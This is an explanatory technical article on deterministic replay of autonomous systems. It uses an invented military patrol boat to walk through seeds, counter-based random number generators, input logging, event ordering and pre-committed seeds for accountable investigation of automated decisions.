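# Deterministic replay of autonomous decisions: seeds, logs and flight recorders

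## What deterministic replay is and what it needs

Deterministic replay means running a computer system again from its records so that it repeats its original behaviour. Programmers use it to find faults that occur only occasionally, and security analysts use it to work out what an intruder did. For military systems that choose their own actions, it offers a way to examine a decision by having the same software make it again.

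After an engagement goes wrong, investigators want to know what the machine sensed, what it computed and whether it would do the same again. In a report on autonomous weapons, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2022) argues that states must have the technical means to trace an incident to whoever was at fault. This is hard when a weapon relies on machine learning, because its users can see the inputs and outputs but not necessarily how one led to the other. Just Security's *Investigating Misconduct in War Is Already Difficult* adds that investigators have to distinguish between malice, a technical glitch and a systemic failing such as poor training or inadequate testing. Responsibility falls on different people in each case, and possibly on nobody if the incident was a pure accident.

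SIPRI also sees an opportunity, because a weapon that runs on computers can log its own workings. Such logs could make the weapon a "glass box" rather than a black box, letting investigators see how it operated. The United Kingdom argued similarly at UN expert talks in 2018 that an autonomous system would need automatic recording anyway to operate legally, and that the recordings might give later investigations better evidence.

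Civilian AI now faces the same demand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability among its principles for AI agents (software that carries out long chains of actions by itself), so that authorised parties can reconstruct and verify what an agent decided. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists the model's complete inputs among the things an investigator needs. Replay gives the investigator more than a log does, because it runs the decision again and lets them stop at any point to examine the model's internal state.

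The method comes from software debugging. A programmer looks for a fault in a simple program by running it repeatedly with the same input and looking closer each time. That stops working when several processors run the program together, because the result can depend on which one reaches shared memory first. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey (1987), in *Debugging Parallel Programs with Instant Replay*, dealt with this on a 128-processor machine by recording only the order in which processes touched shared data and letting each process recompute the data itself. According to Quinn and Alvaro, in *Deterministic Record-and-Replay*, researchers have since built hundreds of record-and-replay systems. One of the best known is rr, which began at Mozilla. O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, reported that rr slowed important programs by less than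 a factor of two and that many developers used it daily.

### The patrol boat, written as a function

This section and later ones use an invented example. An uncrewed patrol boat carries four cameras. At the start of each patrol, its software picks one of three routes at random, A with probability 0.5, B with 0.3 and C with 0.2, so that nobody watching the harbour can predict its route. During the patrol, a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its weights, fixed during training) scores each contact from 0 to 1. If the score is above 0.90, the software passes the contact on as a target. One evening, the boat takes route B and the software passes a fishing vessel on as a target.

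Software like this works in cycles, and each cycle has the form of a mathematical function:

(new state, action) = *f*(state, input, random number)

The state is everything the program carries over from one cycle to the next, such as the boat's estimate of its position, the contacts it is following and the settings its operators have entered. The input is everything that arrives from outside during the cycle, mainly camera frames but also the clock time. The random number, *r*, is between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The function *f* is the software together with the network's weights.

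For the choice of route, *f* returns A if *r* is below 0.5, B if *r* is at least 0.5 but below 0.8, and C otherwise. Suppose *r* was 0.62 that evening, so the boat took route B. The program will return B every time it runs with 0.62. *r* is the only source of chance in the decision, so recording it is enough to make the choice repeatable.

*PEGASUS* (Ng and Jordan, 2013), a paper on planning under uncertainty, gives this idea a formal basis. Its simulator has no random number generator, so the user supplies the random numbers. In the simplest example, an action leads to one outcome with probability 1/3 and to another with probability 2/3, and the simulator returns the first outcome whenever the supplied number is at most 1/3. A deterministic function of this kind exists for any probability distribution over next states. Most simulators written as computer programs already contain one, because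 a procedure that calls a random number generator becomes deterministic once the user supplies the numbers.

Ng and Jordan then treat the whole sequence of random numbers as part of the starting state, and each step uses the next number. They wanted to compare plans under the same random numbers. The same construction works unchanged for the boat's *f*, although *f* describes the controller and their function describes the surrounding world.

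The first cycle's result depends on the starting state, the first input and the first random number. The result of each later cycle of the patrol depends on the state left by the previous cycle, plus a new input and a new random number. Replaying the entire run therefore requires only the starting state, the exact version of the software and the weights, every input and every random number. These are enough to recompute the scores, the intermediate states and the actions, although a stored copy of the actions is worth having as a check.

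A recorder saves a great deal of storage by keeping only what the program could not have computed for itself. Quinn and Alvaro give the example of a 2-gigahertz processor running for ten minutes. At one instruction per clock tick, it executes 1.2 trillion instructions, and listing their addresses at 8 bytes each would take 9.6 terabytes. (They print 1.2 terabytes, which seems to leave out the 8 bytes per address.) Nearly all of those instructions follow from what came before, so the recorder can skip them.

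### What counts as state and input

Most replay failures come from leaving something off the list of what to record. Oppitz (2003) points out in *A Particular Bug Trap* that whoever builds a recorder must first define exactly where the system ends, because everything that crosses that boundary has to be recorded. The boundary can enclose a whole computer, a single program or one module. In rr, it runs between the program and the operating system. When the original program read a file, rr stored the data that came back. During replay, rr puts the stored bytes into memory at the same point instead of opening the file.

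The point at which a program receives an input matters as much as the input's bytes. The patrol boat's software is a real-time program, which means it has to respond to outside events as they happen. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey doubted that such programs were good candidates for their method. Real-time programs often receive input through interrupts, signals that break into the program at arbitrary moments, and a faithful replay has to deliver each interrupt at exactly the same place in the computation.

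AdvantageKit, a logging framework that student teams use for competition robots, collects every sensor value and button press once per cycle and logs them all before the rest of the code can use them. Replay therefore needs only the cycle number for each input, rather than its exact arrival time.

AdvantageKit's *Log Replay Comparison* shows the difference this makes, using data from a 2025 robot. With the inputs restored to their original cycles, the replay matched the real robot on every field displayed, at about 50 times real speed. In an approximation of a rival tool that does not guarantee this timing, the replayed robot diverged from the real one within seconds. The developers are promoting their own product and did not run the rival tool itself, but the mechanism they describe is plausible. A camera measurement arrives late, which makes the position estimate slightly wrong. The code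 then rejects a button press that it accepted in the match, and from then on the replayed and real robots are in different states.

The recorder's position also matters. Many robots run on ROS, a framework in which separate programs exchange messages. Sakib, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out that resending recorded messages can fail to reproduce a fault, because delays and losses differ the second time, so they record at the receiving program instead. On the patrol boat, this means recording the frames that reached the neural network. If the software was busy and dropped a frame from camera 3, a replay that includes that frame gives the network input it didn't receive on the patrol.

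A replay also needs the correct starting state, which can include changes made days earlier. *RVPLAYER* (Choi, Cheng and Zhang, 2022), a study of accident forensics for drones and ground robots, describes an attack in which someone sends a delivery drone a command that raises one control setting from 0.6 to 5.7. The drone flies straight routes and gentle turns for several days without trouble, then crashes while making a sharp turn in a strong gust. With the old setting, it would have made the turn. Even with a complete recording of the last flight, an investigator who assumed factory settings at take-off would start the replay from the wrong state.

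### Deliberate randomness and incidental nondeterminism

The boat's choice of route is deliberate randomness, because someone designed the system to make that choice at random. Incidental nondeterminism is variation that nobody intended. For example, two camera frames can reach the software in a different order from one run to the next, or two parts of the program can race to update the same list of contacts. A graphics processor may also add the same numbers in a different order and get a slightly different total.

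In *Execution replay and debugging*, Ronsse, De Bosschere and Chassin de Kergommeaux (2000) similarly distinguish intentional races in parallel programs from accidental ones. An intentional race may, for instance, have processes compete for the next piece of work so that none sits idle. Accidental races usually result from poor coordination between processes.

Deliberate randomness is much the easier of the two to deal with, although it looks like the greater obstacle to accountability. It enters at known places in the code, where a programmer can save the random number or whatever is needed to regenerate it. AdvantageKit's *Non-Deterministic Data Sources* warns that random number generation "cannot be recreated in a simulator". That is true of a number that the program draws internally and never logs, but a number logged as an input can be replayed like any other.

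Incidental nondeterminism is a more serious problem. If the same state, input and random number can give two different results, then *f* is not a function, and a perfect record of all three will not guarantee a replay. Engineers can record how each race turned out, as LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey did, which in effect adds another input. Or they can remove the variation, as rr does by running only one thread (one strand of a program's work) at a time and recording when it switches between them. O'Callahan and colleagues acknowledge that this greatly slows programs that keep many processors busy, and a neural network that processes video from four cameras is likely to be such a program.

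The distinction also means there are two correct answers when investigators ask whether the boat would do the same again. With the recorded *r*, it takes route B every time, which explains the incident. With a fresh draw, it takes route B in three patrols out of ten and might never meet the fishing vessel on the other seven, which is relevant to the risk of another incident.

### Kinds of replay

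Replay can mean two different things. In *re-execution*, the original software computes its decisions again from the recorded inputs. In *playback*, a screen or program presents the recorded outputs in order without computing anything. Playback of the boat's log would show the fishing vessel, a score of 0.93 and the word "target" even if the log were mistaken or forged. Re-execution feeds the frames to the network again, which checks whether the network produces 0.93. It can also yield values that nobody saved at the time, such as the score from one camera alone.

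Many systems combine re-execution with playback. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a design for agents built on language models, whose replies to the same prompt can vary. The system stores each reply. During replay it re-executes the code around the model but supplies the stored replies instead of calling the model again. The paper calls a successful run in its strict mode proof that the original run is reproducible. This is true of the surrounding code, where a hidden clock read would make the strict test fail, but it is not evidence that the model would produce the same reply twice. The same design on the patrol boat would store the network's scores and replay them without rerunning the network, which is the step that investigators most want to examine.

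Investigators can also change something before re-execution and see what follows, for example by raising the boat's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95. The result is valid up to the first action that differs from the original run. After that, the boat would have been somewhere else and its cameras would have seen other things, so the recorded frames no longer apply. Choi and colleagues get past this limit by estimating outside disturbances such as wind separately from the effects of the vehicle's own motors, then applying those disturbances to a simulated vehicle that can behave differently.

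A re-execution can match the original to different degrees. A *bit-exact* replay is identical to the original in every stored bit. O'Callahan and colleagues aim for this within rr's boundary, where memory and processor registers match the original with a few listed exceptions. The usual check is a hash, a short string computed from the data that changes if any bit of the data changes. An investigator can compare two runs of many gigabytes by comparing their hashes, and can confirm in the same way that the weights in the laboratory are the ones that were on the boat.

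A *decision-exact* replay reproduces every action, though internal numbers may differ slightly. If the fishing vessel scored 0.93127 at sea and 0.93125 in the laboratory, the replay is not bit-exact, but both scores are above the 0.90 threshold, so the boat does the same thing. If the scores had been 0.90001 and 0.89999, the same difference would have changed the vessel's classification from a target to a passing boat.

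Data centres have long accepted replay that looks identical only from the outside. *HyCoR* (Zhou and Tamir, 2021) describes a backup server that takes over when the main one fails. The backup starts from a checkpoint, a saved copy of the main server's internal state, and replays the short period between the checkpoint and the failure. Clients must see the same answers, but the backup can end in a different internal state, as long as the main server could have reached that state while giving those answers.

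## Recording the random choices

The 0.62 used to choose route B for the patrol boat came from a pseudorandom generator, a deterministic procedure whose numbers look random. L'Ecuyer, Nadeau-Chamard and colleagues (2021), in *Multiple Streams with Recurrence-Based, Counter-Based, and Splittable Random Number Generators*, describe such a generator as an internal state with two rules. One rule turns the current state into the next, and the other turns a state into an output between 0 and 1. The seed determines the starting state.

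A toy generator, small enough to work by hand, shows the mechanism. Its state is a three-digit number:

new state = last three digits of (21 × old state + 91)

random number = first two digits of the new state, placed after a decimal point

With a seed of 692, the first step gives 21 × 692 + 91 = 14,623. The new state is 623 and the random number is 0.62. The second step gives 13,174, so the state becomes 174 and the number is 0.17. The third number is 0.74. Anyone who starts from 692 gets the same list, and after 1,000 steps the generator returns to 692 and the list repeats.

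Real generators work the same way but with a much larger state. The Mersenne Twister, Python's default, stores 624 integers of 32 bits each and a position among them, about 2.5 kilobytes. Its sequence repeats after 2^19937 − 1 steps. An investigator cannot recover the state from a single output. Even in the toy generator, ten different states give 0.62, so an investigator who has only that number can repeat the choice of route but cannot work out which number came next.

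Laying the three routes' probabilities end to end gives cut-offs at 0.5 and 0.8, so a draw of 0.62 selects route B. How a draw exactly on a cut-off is treated depends on the code. The general rule given by L'Ecuyer and colleagues is to take the first option whose running total reaches the draw, which would assign exactly 0.50 to route A, but the boat's software assigns it to route B. The toy generator produces 0.50 once in every hundred draws, so an investigator who used the general rule would sometimes get the wrong route.

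### Why the seed alone is not enough

The seed would be almost a complete record if the route planner were the only component that took random numbers. Suppose a second thread on the boat picks a camera at random to check for faults. On the evening of the incident, the planner took the first number, 0.62, and the camera thread took the second. In the replay, the camera thread runs first and takes 0.62, so the planner gets 0.17 and selects route A. The generator has produced the same list from the same seed, but the numbers have gone to different components.

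Differences in thread timing are only one cause. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes another in Ollama, a program for running language models. Ollama picks each next word, or piece of a word, at random from a shortlist, but skips the random draw when the shortlist has only one entry. A checking program that draws anyway will be one random number ahead of Ollama from then on.

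Investigators can also cause the problem themselves by changing something before a replay. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) gives the example of a simulated epidemic. The program draws one random number to decide whether person 1 catches the disease and, if so, a second to set the incubation period. The third number then decides whether person 2 is infected. If a vaccine protects person 1, the program skips the incubation draw and uses the second number for person 2, which may change whether person 2 is infected even though the two people never met. Raising the boat's threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 could have the same effect. If the software draws a random number for each target that meets the threshold, losing one target shifts every later draw.

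Changes to the code can have this effect too. Dropbox's engineers, quoted in sysdesign-wiki's *Seed-Recorded Failure Reproducibility*, run tens of millions of randomised tests a night and record each failure with its seed and the exact version of the code.

The version of the generator also matters. In *Reproducible AI Requires Reproducible Randomness*, Bertrand, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) gave the seed 42 to four Python interfaces that all ran the Mersenne Twister. The first number was 0.639 from Python's own module, 0.375 from NumPy's older interface, 0.542 from NumPy's newer interface and 0.882 from PyTorch. On the patrol boat, those numbers would select routes B, A, B and C.

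Bertrand and colleagues then copied one complete internal state into all four. The first three now agreed, but PyTorch still returned 0.882 because it converts the generator's integers into fractions differently. Counting draws can also mislead, because PyTorch uses up two of the generator's outputs for each 32-bit integer a program requests.

The log must therefore record the algorithm, the library and its version. It must also record the generator's state at each checkpoint, or the seed and the number of outputs used so far. Each output must be matched to the component that used it, for example output 1 to the route planner and output 2 to the camera check. The replay software can then hold output 1 for the planner even if the camera thread requests a number first. LeBlanc and Mellor-Crummey used the same approach for shared memory.

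Giving each kind of decision its own generator reduces bookkeeping. In *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024) name each kind of decision, turn the name into a number and add that number to a master seed to seed its generator. L'Ecuyer and colleagues advise assigning generators by logical role and never by thread or processor, because the division of work among threads can change between runs. With separate generators, the boat's camera thread could no longer disturb the route, but two threads that both made camera checks could still take each other's numbers.

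### Computing each draw from its own label

The order of draws stops mattering if a program can compute any number on the list directly, without going through the ones before it. Salmon, Moraes and colleagues (2011), in *Parallel Random Numbers*, designed generators of this kind, called counter-based generators, for computers with very large numbers of processors. Their formula is

x_n = b_k(n)

Here *n* is a counter, *k* is a key that acts as a seed, and *b* is a function that scrambles *n* in a way that depends on *k*. The scrambling methods come from cipher design. In Philox, one of the generators in the paper, each round multiplies part of the counter by a fixed constant, splits the product into an upper and a lower half, and mixes the upper half with the key and another part of the counter. The recommended version uses ten rounds. The scrambling is meant to make each output bit change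 about half the time when one input bit changes.

Salmon and colleagues suggest building the counter from labels that the program already has, such as an object's identifier and the time step. For the boat, the formula becomes

*r* = *g*(key, decision number, component number)

The route planner is component 1, the camera check is component 2, and the patrol's key is *K*. Suppose that *g*(*K*, 1, 1) is 0.62 and *g*(*K*, 1, 2) is 0.17. If the camera thread runs first in the replay, it computes 0.17, as it did at sea. The planner then computes 0.62 and selects route B. A new component 3 would compute *g*(*K*, 1, 3) without changing the other two numbers.

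The decision number has to count only the component's own decisions. If the whole boat shared a single count, the threads would race for the next number and the original problem would return. Buffalo and colleagues give a similar warning about identifiers that a program assigns in order of creation. If the boat numbers its contacts as it detects them, for instance, the fishing vessel could be contact 7 at sea and contact 8 in a replay.

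The program must also never use the same key and counter for two different decisions, because it would get the same number both times. If a boat's computer restarted mid-patrol and began counting decisions from 1 again, it would repeat its earlier draws. Including the number of restarts in the counter prevents this.

Buffalo and colleagues also describe a test that adds a vaccine with no effect to their epidemic model. Every result should stay the same, even though the program makes an extra draw for each person vaccinated. The boat's developers could similarly add a component that draws random numbers and discards them. If anything else changes, some draw still depends on order. An unchanged result is encouraging but does not prove that every draw is independent of order.

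Common libraries now include these generators. In Google's machine-learning library JAX, the program passes a key each time it generates a random number. JAX's *Pseudorandom numbers* shows two calls with the same key both returning −0.0283. According to NumPy's *Philox counter-based RNG*, a program can set the key and counter directly.

The log still has to name the library. Bertrand and colleagues found that NumPy advances the counter before producing its first output, so it starts one step later than the reference version of Philox. PyTorch lets users set only half of the counter. In JAX, drawing three numbers in one call gives different numbers from drawing them one at a time with three separate keys.

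A boat that is supposed to be unpredictable needs a stronger scrambling function than Philox, and the key must stay secret from the enemy. The documentation for Random123, the library that Salmon and Moraes wrote, warns that its generators are unsuitable for security. Salmon and colleagues also tested a generator built on the full AES cipher. On processors with built-in AES instructions, it took 1.7 clock cycles per byte, faster than the Mersenne Twister they compared it with. A boat that chooses one route per patrol could use even a slow cipher without a noticeable delay.

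### Randomness from hardware

Some computers take random numbers from a physical process, such as thermal noise in a diode or the arrival of photons. These devices have no seed and can't be made to produce the same numbers again. L'Ecuyer and colleagues consider such sources necessary for cryptography but unsuitable where a program has to repeat an exact sequence. A recorder makes it possible to replay the numbers by treating the device as another sensor and logging its output before the rest of the software uses it.

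It is usually simpler to read the hardware once, at the start of the patrol, and use the result as the key for a counter-based generator. The key is then as unpredictable as the device can make it, and the log has to record only that one reading.

Programs also use random numbers where programmers do not expect them. According to sysdesign-wiki, Python and Rust randomise the internal layout of some lookup tables by default, partly to protect against attackers who send inputs chosen to slow the program down. This can change the order in which a program goes through the entries. Some of TensorFlow's functions choose a random seed if the programmer has not set one. Developers have to find these sources and either fix their seeds or log them.

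### Seeds or draws

Seeds take up almost no space. The key and counter of the common version of Philox occupy 24 bytes, and they determine every random number for the patrol. Logging the draws themselves also takes little space for rare decisions, since the choice of route needs only 8 bytes. The log becomes large when a component uses random numbers constantly. Suppose the boat estimates its position by testing 10,000 random guesses ten times a second, with one 8-byte number for each guess. Over an eight-hour patrol, those draws would fill 23 gigabytes.

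Logged draws remain usable even if nobody can find or run the original generator ten years later. A sensible recorder would keep the seed for everything and also log the draws behind important choices, such as the route. Investigators could then check the regenerated draws against the log. If the generator produces 0.58 where the log has 0.62, they may have the wrong library version, a damaged log or a forged one. Both numbers select route B, so comparing only the actions would miss the discrepancy.

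### Checking that the action followed from the draw

For the boat's route, the check takes a few minutes. The investigator computes *g*(*K*, 1, 1) from the logged key and compares the result with the logged 0.62. The investigator then finds the probabilities in force that evening, applies the cut-offs from the software version in use at the time, gets route B, and compares this with the route in the log and the boat's recorded track. The probabilities have to be in the record too, because if an operator had raised route A's probability to 0.7 that afternoon, 0.62 should have selected A.

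*EigenAI* (2026) describes a design for language-model services whose customers can verify the results. The operator records the seed and the selection rule in a receipt, and anyone can then check whether an output matches them.

The check is harder when the options' chances depend on scores from a neural network. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, study language models that add random noise to the score of each possible next token (a word or part of one) and choose the highest total. Their verifier recomputes the scores, regenerates the noise from the shared seed and sees which token wins. It agreed with the original on more than 98% of tokens. For the rest, it measures how far the original choice trails the winner:

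gap = highest total − total of the option actually chosen

The seed fixes the noise, so an honest provider's gaps can come only from small numerical differences in the scores. If the boat chose its route this way, rounding could plausibly explain why the chosen route trailed by 0.00001, but a gap of 2 should make the investigator suspect different software, settings or seed. Karvonen and colleagues combine the results from many tokens because one token usually provides too little evidence. A boat that makes one such choice per patrol provides much less evidence, so only a large gap would mean much.

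### Fixing the seed before the mission

Even a perfect match shows only that route B followed from the seed. An operator who wanted route B could have tried seeds until one gave it, which would take about three attempts on average. Finding a seed that gives route B on ten evenings in a row would take about 170,000 attempts, which a laptop can easily do. The operator could then log the chosen seed and pass every check described above.

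The same problem arises in airport security. *Accountable Algorithms*, from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, asks how a traveller picked for a "random" search can tell whether the choice was random. Boing Boing's *An accountable algorithm for running a secure random checkpoint* (2012) quotes a solution. Before the checkpoint opens, officials choose a secret number *R* and commit to it, for instance by publishing its hash, so that they cannot change it later. They then roll dice in public to get a second number, *S*, and use *R* + *S* as the day's key. A function of the key and each traveller's name decides who gets searched. At the end of the day, officials reveal *R*, and anyone can check the selections.

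Travellers cannot predict a search because they don't know *R*, and officials cannot steer the result because they commit to *R* before they know *S*. Educated Guesswork describes a variant for picking names from a published list. Its seed comes from numbers that nobody likely to cheat can control, such as lottery results or the last digits of stock prices.

For the patrol boat, the operator could commit to *R* before the mission, and an inspector outside the unit could then supply *S*. The commitment must also cover the software version, the route probabilities and the numbering of components and decisions. Otherwise the operator could keep the agreed key and renumber the route planner until it drew a convenient number. The log must include cancelled patrols too, because an operator who disliked route C could cancel the departure and count the next attempt as a new decision.

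## Recording inputs, internal state and the order of events

Investigators can use the patrol's logged key to regenerate every random number the boat used. The recorder has to store the boat's camera images, operator commands and clock readings during the patrol, because investigators cannot regenerate them. It also has to store enough timing information to put them in the right order.

### What enters the system and where to capture it

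PX4, an open-source autopilot for drones, can replay its flight logs. PX4's *System-wide Replay* lists the inputs to the whole system as the sensors, the pilot's radio control, commands in MAVLink (a message format that drones and ground stations share) and the file system. To replay a single module, an engineer lists only the messages it receives.

For the patrol boat, the inventory might look like this:

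| Input | Where to capture it | What engineers can easily miss |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and radar data | Where the neural network or tracker receives it | Frames that the software dropped |
| Clock readings | At the function that returns the time | Timeouts, which also depend on the clock |
| Operator commands | After the boat has decoded them | The cycle in which each command took effect |
| Radio messages from other vessels | After the boat has decoded them | Messages that arrived late or twice |
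| Settings | At start-up and at every change | Changes from earlier patrols |
| Map and mission files | When the software loads them | A new file loaded during the patrol |

PX4 captures most of its inputs on its message bus, the internal channel through which modules exchange data. The recorder has to log every message that a replayed module receives. Logging one in ten may be enough to graph the flight, but the module would then receive different input in replay than it did in flight.

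During replay, PX4 adds a constant to each message's main timestamp so that old messages match the present clock. Any other time in the message must therefore be relative to the main timestamp. Suppose a message sent at 5,000 milliseconds also gives the absolute time of a measurement, 4,980 milliseconds. If replay adds 1,000,000 milliseconds to the main timestamp only, a measurement that was 20 milliseconds old appears to be about 1,000 seconds old.

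A program can read the clock at any point in its code, which makes clock readings hard to track down. PX4 avoids this problem in its estimator, the module that works out the drone's position and movement. According to *Modules Reference*, from an older PX4 guide, the estimator in replay mode takes the time from the sensor messages instead of the system clock.

### How the same inputs lead to different runs

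Suppose the boat also has a radar, and its tracker estimates the distance to each contact. Whenever a measurement arrives, the tracker moves its estimate halfway towards it:

new estimate = (old estimate + measurement) / 2

The current estimate is 1,000 metres. The radar measures 1,040 metres and the camera measures 980 metres at the same moment. If the radar message arrives first, the estimate goes to 1,020 and then to 1,000. If the camera message arrives first, the estimate goes to 990 and then to 1,015. A boat that checks the estimate after both messages and slows down for anything within 1,010 metres would slow down only in the first run, although both runs had the same two measurements.

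This can easily happen in ROS 2, the current version of the robot framework ROS. *Deterministic Execution of ROS 2 Applications via Lingua Franca* (Teper, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a component that sends two messages through different components to a fourth. Processing times and network delays decide which arrives first. *One Behavior, Out of Order* (Huang, Khodabandeloo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with only one path, in which a planner issues a command every 20 milliseconds, using the latest objects that a detector has found in camera images. In one run the detector's timing varies slightly, and the planner bases a command on image 2 instead of image 3.

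Software can also lose frames. Menard, Goens and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Determinism in Adaptive AUTOSAR*, tested a demonstration brake assistant from AUTOSAR, a consortium that sets software standards for cars. The assistant's components wake every 50 milliseconds and read from buffers that hold one item each. If a new frame arrives before a component has read the old one, the new frame overwrites it. The component that detects vehicles needs a frame and the lane position calculated from it, but it sometimes received a mismatched pair.

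Over 20 runs, the rate of dropped and mismatched inputs ranged from 0.018% to 22.25% and averaged 5.60%. Menard and colleagues think the rate depended largely on when each component happened to start. The recorder should therefore log which frame each component read.

Engineers can either log the order in which things happened or build the software so that the order of arrival makes no difference.

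### Logging the order

On a single processor, programs take turns, and the recorder has to note each switch. This is simple when a program stops to wait for a message, because it always stops at a known place in the code. But a hardware interrupt can stop it anywhere. The address of the current instruction is then not enough to identify when in the run the program stopped, because a loop may pass through the same address thousands of times.

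In *Replay Debugging of Complex Real-Time Systems*, Sundmark, Thane and colleagues (2003) distinguished one pass through a loop from another by also storing a checksum of the program's registers and stack, which hold its working data and usually change between passes. The checksums are not guaranteed to be unique, but storing the full contents at every switch would have taken much more time and space.

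The researchers tried the method on ABB's controller for factory robots and on a Saab system that warns military pilots about surrounding radar stations and offers countermeasures. Both systems used VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system, which let the researchers insert their own code at each switch between tasks. They also wrapped the operating system's calls for waiting and for sending messages, so that most of the application code could stay unchanged.

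| | ABB robot controller | Saab radar-warning system |
|---|---|---|
| Size | About 2.5 million lines of code and 70 tasks | About 90 tasks, reduced to 20 for the study |
| Data recorded | Messages between tasks, outside inputs, and the internal state of three tasks | Messages between tasks |
| Processor time to log task switches | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Processor time to log data | 3% for the most demanding task | 1.9% |
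| Log rate | 2 megabytes per second | 12 to 15 kilobytes per second |
| Replay | On the robot's own computer | None, only recording |

The three ABB tasks used about 60% of the processor time and accounted for more than 96% of the data flow. Only the recording of their state required changes throughout the application code.

To replay a run, the researchers' tool set a breakpoint (a place where the debugger halts the program) wherever the original run could have switched tasks. It then forced the tasks to run in the recorded order. Sundmark and colleagues concluded that replay is practical for systems of this size. They did not say how many runs they replayed or how closely the results matched, so the study is better evidence about the overhead of recording than about the accuracy of replay. The Saab recordings lacked the tasks' internal state and the data from outside devices, so they could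 not have supported a full replay.

To save space, the ABB recorder did not log values that the software set at start-up and then left unchanged in test runs. If one of these values changed for the first time during an accident, investigators would not find the change in the log.

Sundmark and colleagues recommend leaving the recorder in the finished product. Recording takes time, so adding or removing the recorder can change the order of events and make a fault appear or disappear. When the overhead is a few percent, the manufacturer can test the system with the recorder running and sell it unchanged.

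### Where a replay can start

Both systems wrote their logs to circular buffers, which overwrite their oldest entries when full. The buffers covered different lengths of time, so part of the longer logs was useless for replay.

Suppose that when the patrol boat passes the fishing vessel on as a target, its log of task switches covers the last 60 seconds, its radar log the last 45 and its camera log the last 20. The boat saved checkpoints 15 and 45 seconds before the decision. Replay can start from the later checkpoint, because every log is complete from there on, but not from the earlier one, because 25 seconds of camera frames are missing. If the most recent checkpoint had been 25 seconds old, investigators would have had a saved state and three partly useful logs, but they could not have replayed the decision.

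Huselius, Thane and Sundmark (2003), in *Availability Guarantee for Deterministic Replay Starting Points in Real-Time Systems*, looked at how to prevent this. In their method, a replay can start at a point in a task only if the log holds both a checkpoint of the task's state and a matching entry in the record of task switches. If all tasks share one buffer, a task that writes constantly can push out another task's only checkpoint. Separate buffers prevent that, but engineers must size each one in advance, which is difficult when the workload is irregular.

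Huselius and colleagues propose a common pool of memory divided among several queues. One queue holds the task switches, and each task has at least one queue for its own data. When a new entry needs space, the recorder checks one old record in each queue and takes space from the queue that can best spare it. Engineers can set a minimum size for each queue, large enough to keep at least one complete checkpoint. They designed the procedure to take the same time whatever the queues contain, so that the recorder does not add timing variations. Huselius and colleagues had not yet tested it when they published.

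### Making the order irrelevant

*Pylot* (Gog, Kalra and colleagues, 2021) describes a research platform for self-driving cars that removes the race between messages. Pylot is a dataflow system, meaning its components communicate only through fixed streams of timestamped messages. After a component has sent all its messages for a timestamp, it sends a *watermark*, a message marking that timestamp as complete. The next component waits for the watermark on every stream it needs before it starts computing.

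On the patrol boat, the radar component would send its 1,040-metre measurement with the timestamp 100, followed by a watermark for 100. The camera component would do the same with its 980-metre measurement. If the camera's messages arrive first, the tracker holds them until the radar's watermark arrives. It then processes the radar measurement before the camera measurement, as its code specifies, and gets 1,000 metres every time. A camera that has detected nothing still sends its watermark, so the tracker can proceed without a measurement from it.

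Gog and colleagues point out that this turns the software into a Kahn process network, a provably deterministic design. Each component reads its streams in order and waits if a stream is empty, so its behavior cannot depend on which stream's message arrived first. The guarantee holds only if each component gives the same output for the same input, which a neural network on a graphics processor may not do.

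Waiting for watermarks is risky on a vehicle, because if the boat's camera fails, its watermark never arrives and the tracker stops. The boat would need a time limit on the wait. Whether a slow watermark arrived within that limit would again depend on timing, so the recorder would have to log every timeout.

Menard and colleagues built the waiting time into their repaired brake assistant. A component that receives a message with timestamp *t* holds it until

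*t* + *D* + *L* + *E*

where *D* is the time allowed for the sender to finish, *L* is the longest expected network delay and *E* is the largest difference between the computers' clocks. After that, no message with an earlier timestamp should still be on its way. For the component that finds the lane, *D* was 25 milliseconds, *L* was 5 and *E* was 0, so the next component held a message stamped 100 until 130.

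The allowances along the chain add up to 75 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about a metre. In return, the dropped and mismatched frames disappeared. If a component exceeds its allowance, the software reports an error, which is much more useful to an investigator than a wrong frame that nobody noticed.

Huang and colleagues fix the times at which every component reads and writes. In their example, the detector reads an image at 30 milliseconds and always releases its result at 55, even if it finished at 40. The result reaches the planner's process at 59, in time for the command at 60. A component with no output sends an empty message. AUTOSAR's standard for simpler car controllers already supports a similar rule, but Huang and colleagues have so far applied theirs to ROS 2 only in simulation.

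The best test of how much order matters is in *RSLCPP* (Sagmeister, Weinmann and colleagues, 2026), which ran all the components of a ROS 2 system in one thread and moved the simulated clock forward only when no work was left. The test program updated a hash at every step, so any change in order or timing would change the final value. Each step also paused for a random time of up to 20 milliseconds. After 100 runs on each of six processors, all 600 results were identical.

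Sagmeister and colleagues then tried a program that works out a car's movement from laser scans. Under ordinary ROS 2, its results varied considerably on two server processors, but a fast desktop processor gave the same result every time. A developer who used only the desktop would have missed the problem. With the order fixed, every processor gave the same result. Running everything in one thread is too slow for many real vehicles, and they intend their tool for testing.

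Converting existing software can be difficult. Teper and colleagues built a tool that runs unmodified ROS 2 components in a fixed order, but it cannot handle every ROS 2 design. If several components send to the same channel, for instance, the receiver cannot identify the sender of each message, so the tool has no basis for ordering them.

### Rebuilding a planner's inputs afterwards

If a system neither fixes nor logs the order of events, investigators may still be able to work out what one module received. Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this in *DeFT* for the planner in Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. In one simulated scenario, the same version of Apollo sometimes cut off a waiting car and hit it, but avoided the collision in 16 of 20 runs. The planner itself was deterministic. The outcomes differed because of which messages it had received when it began each calculation.

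Apollo's planner uses the latest message it has received about the route, the car's position, the traffic lights and the expected movements of other road users. The ordinary log contains all these messages and the planner's output, but it does not link them. DeFT reconstructs the link in several steps:

- It rules out any message published after the planner's output.
- It estimates when the planner started, which must be between the message that triggered the calculation and the output.
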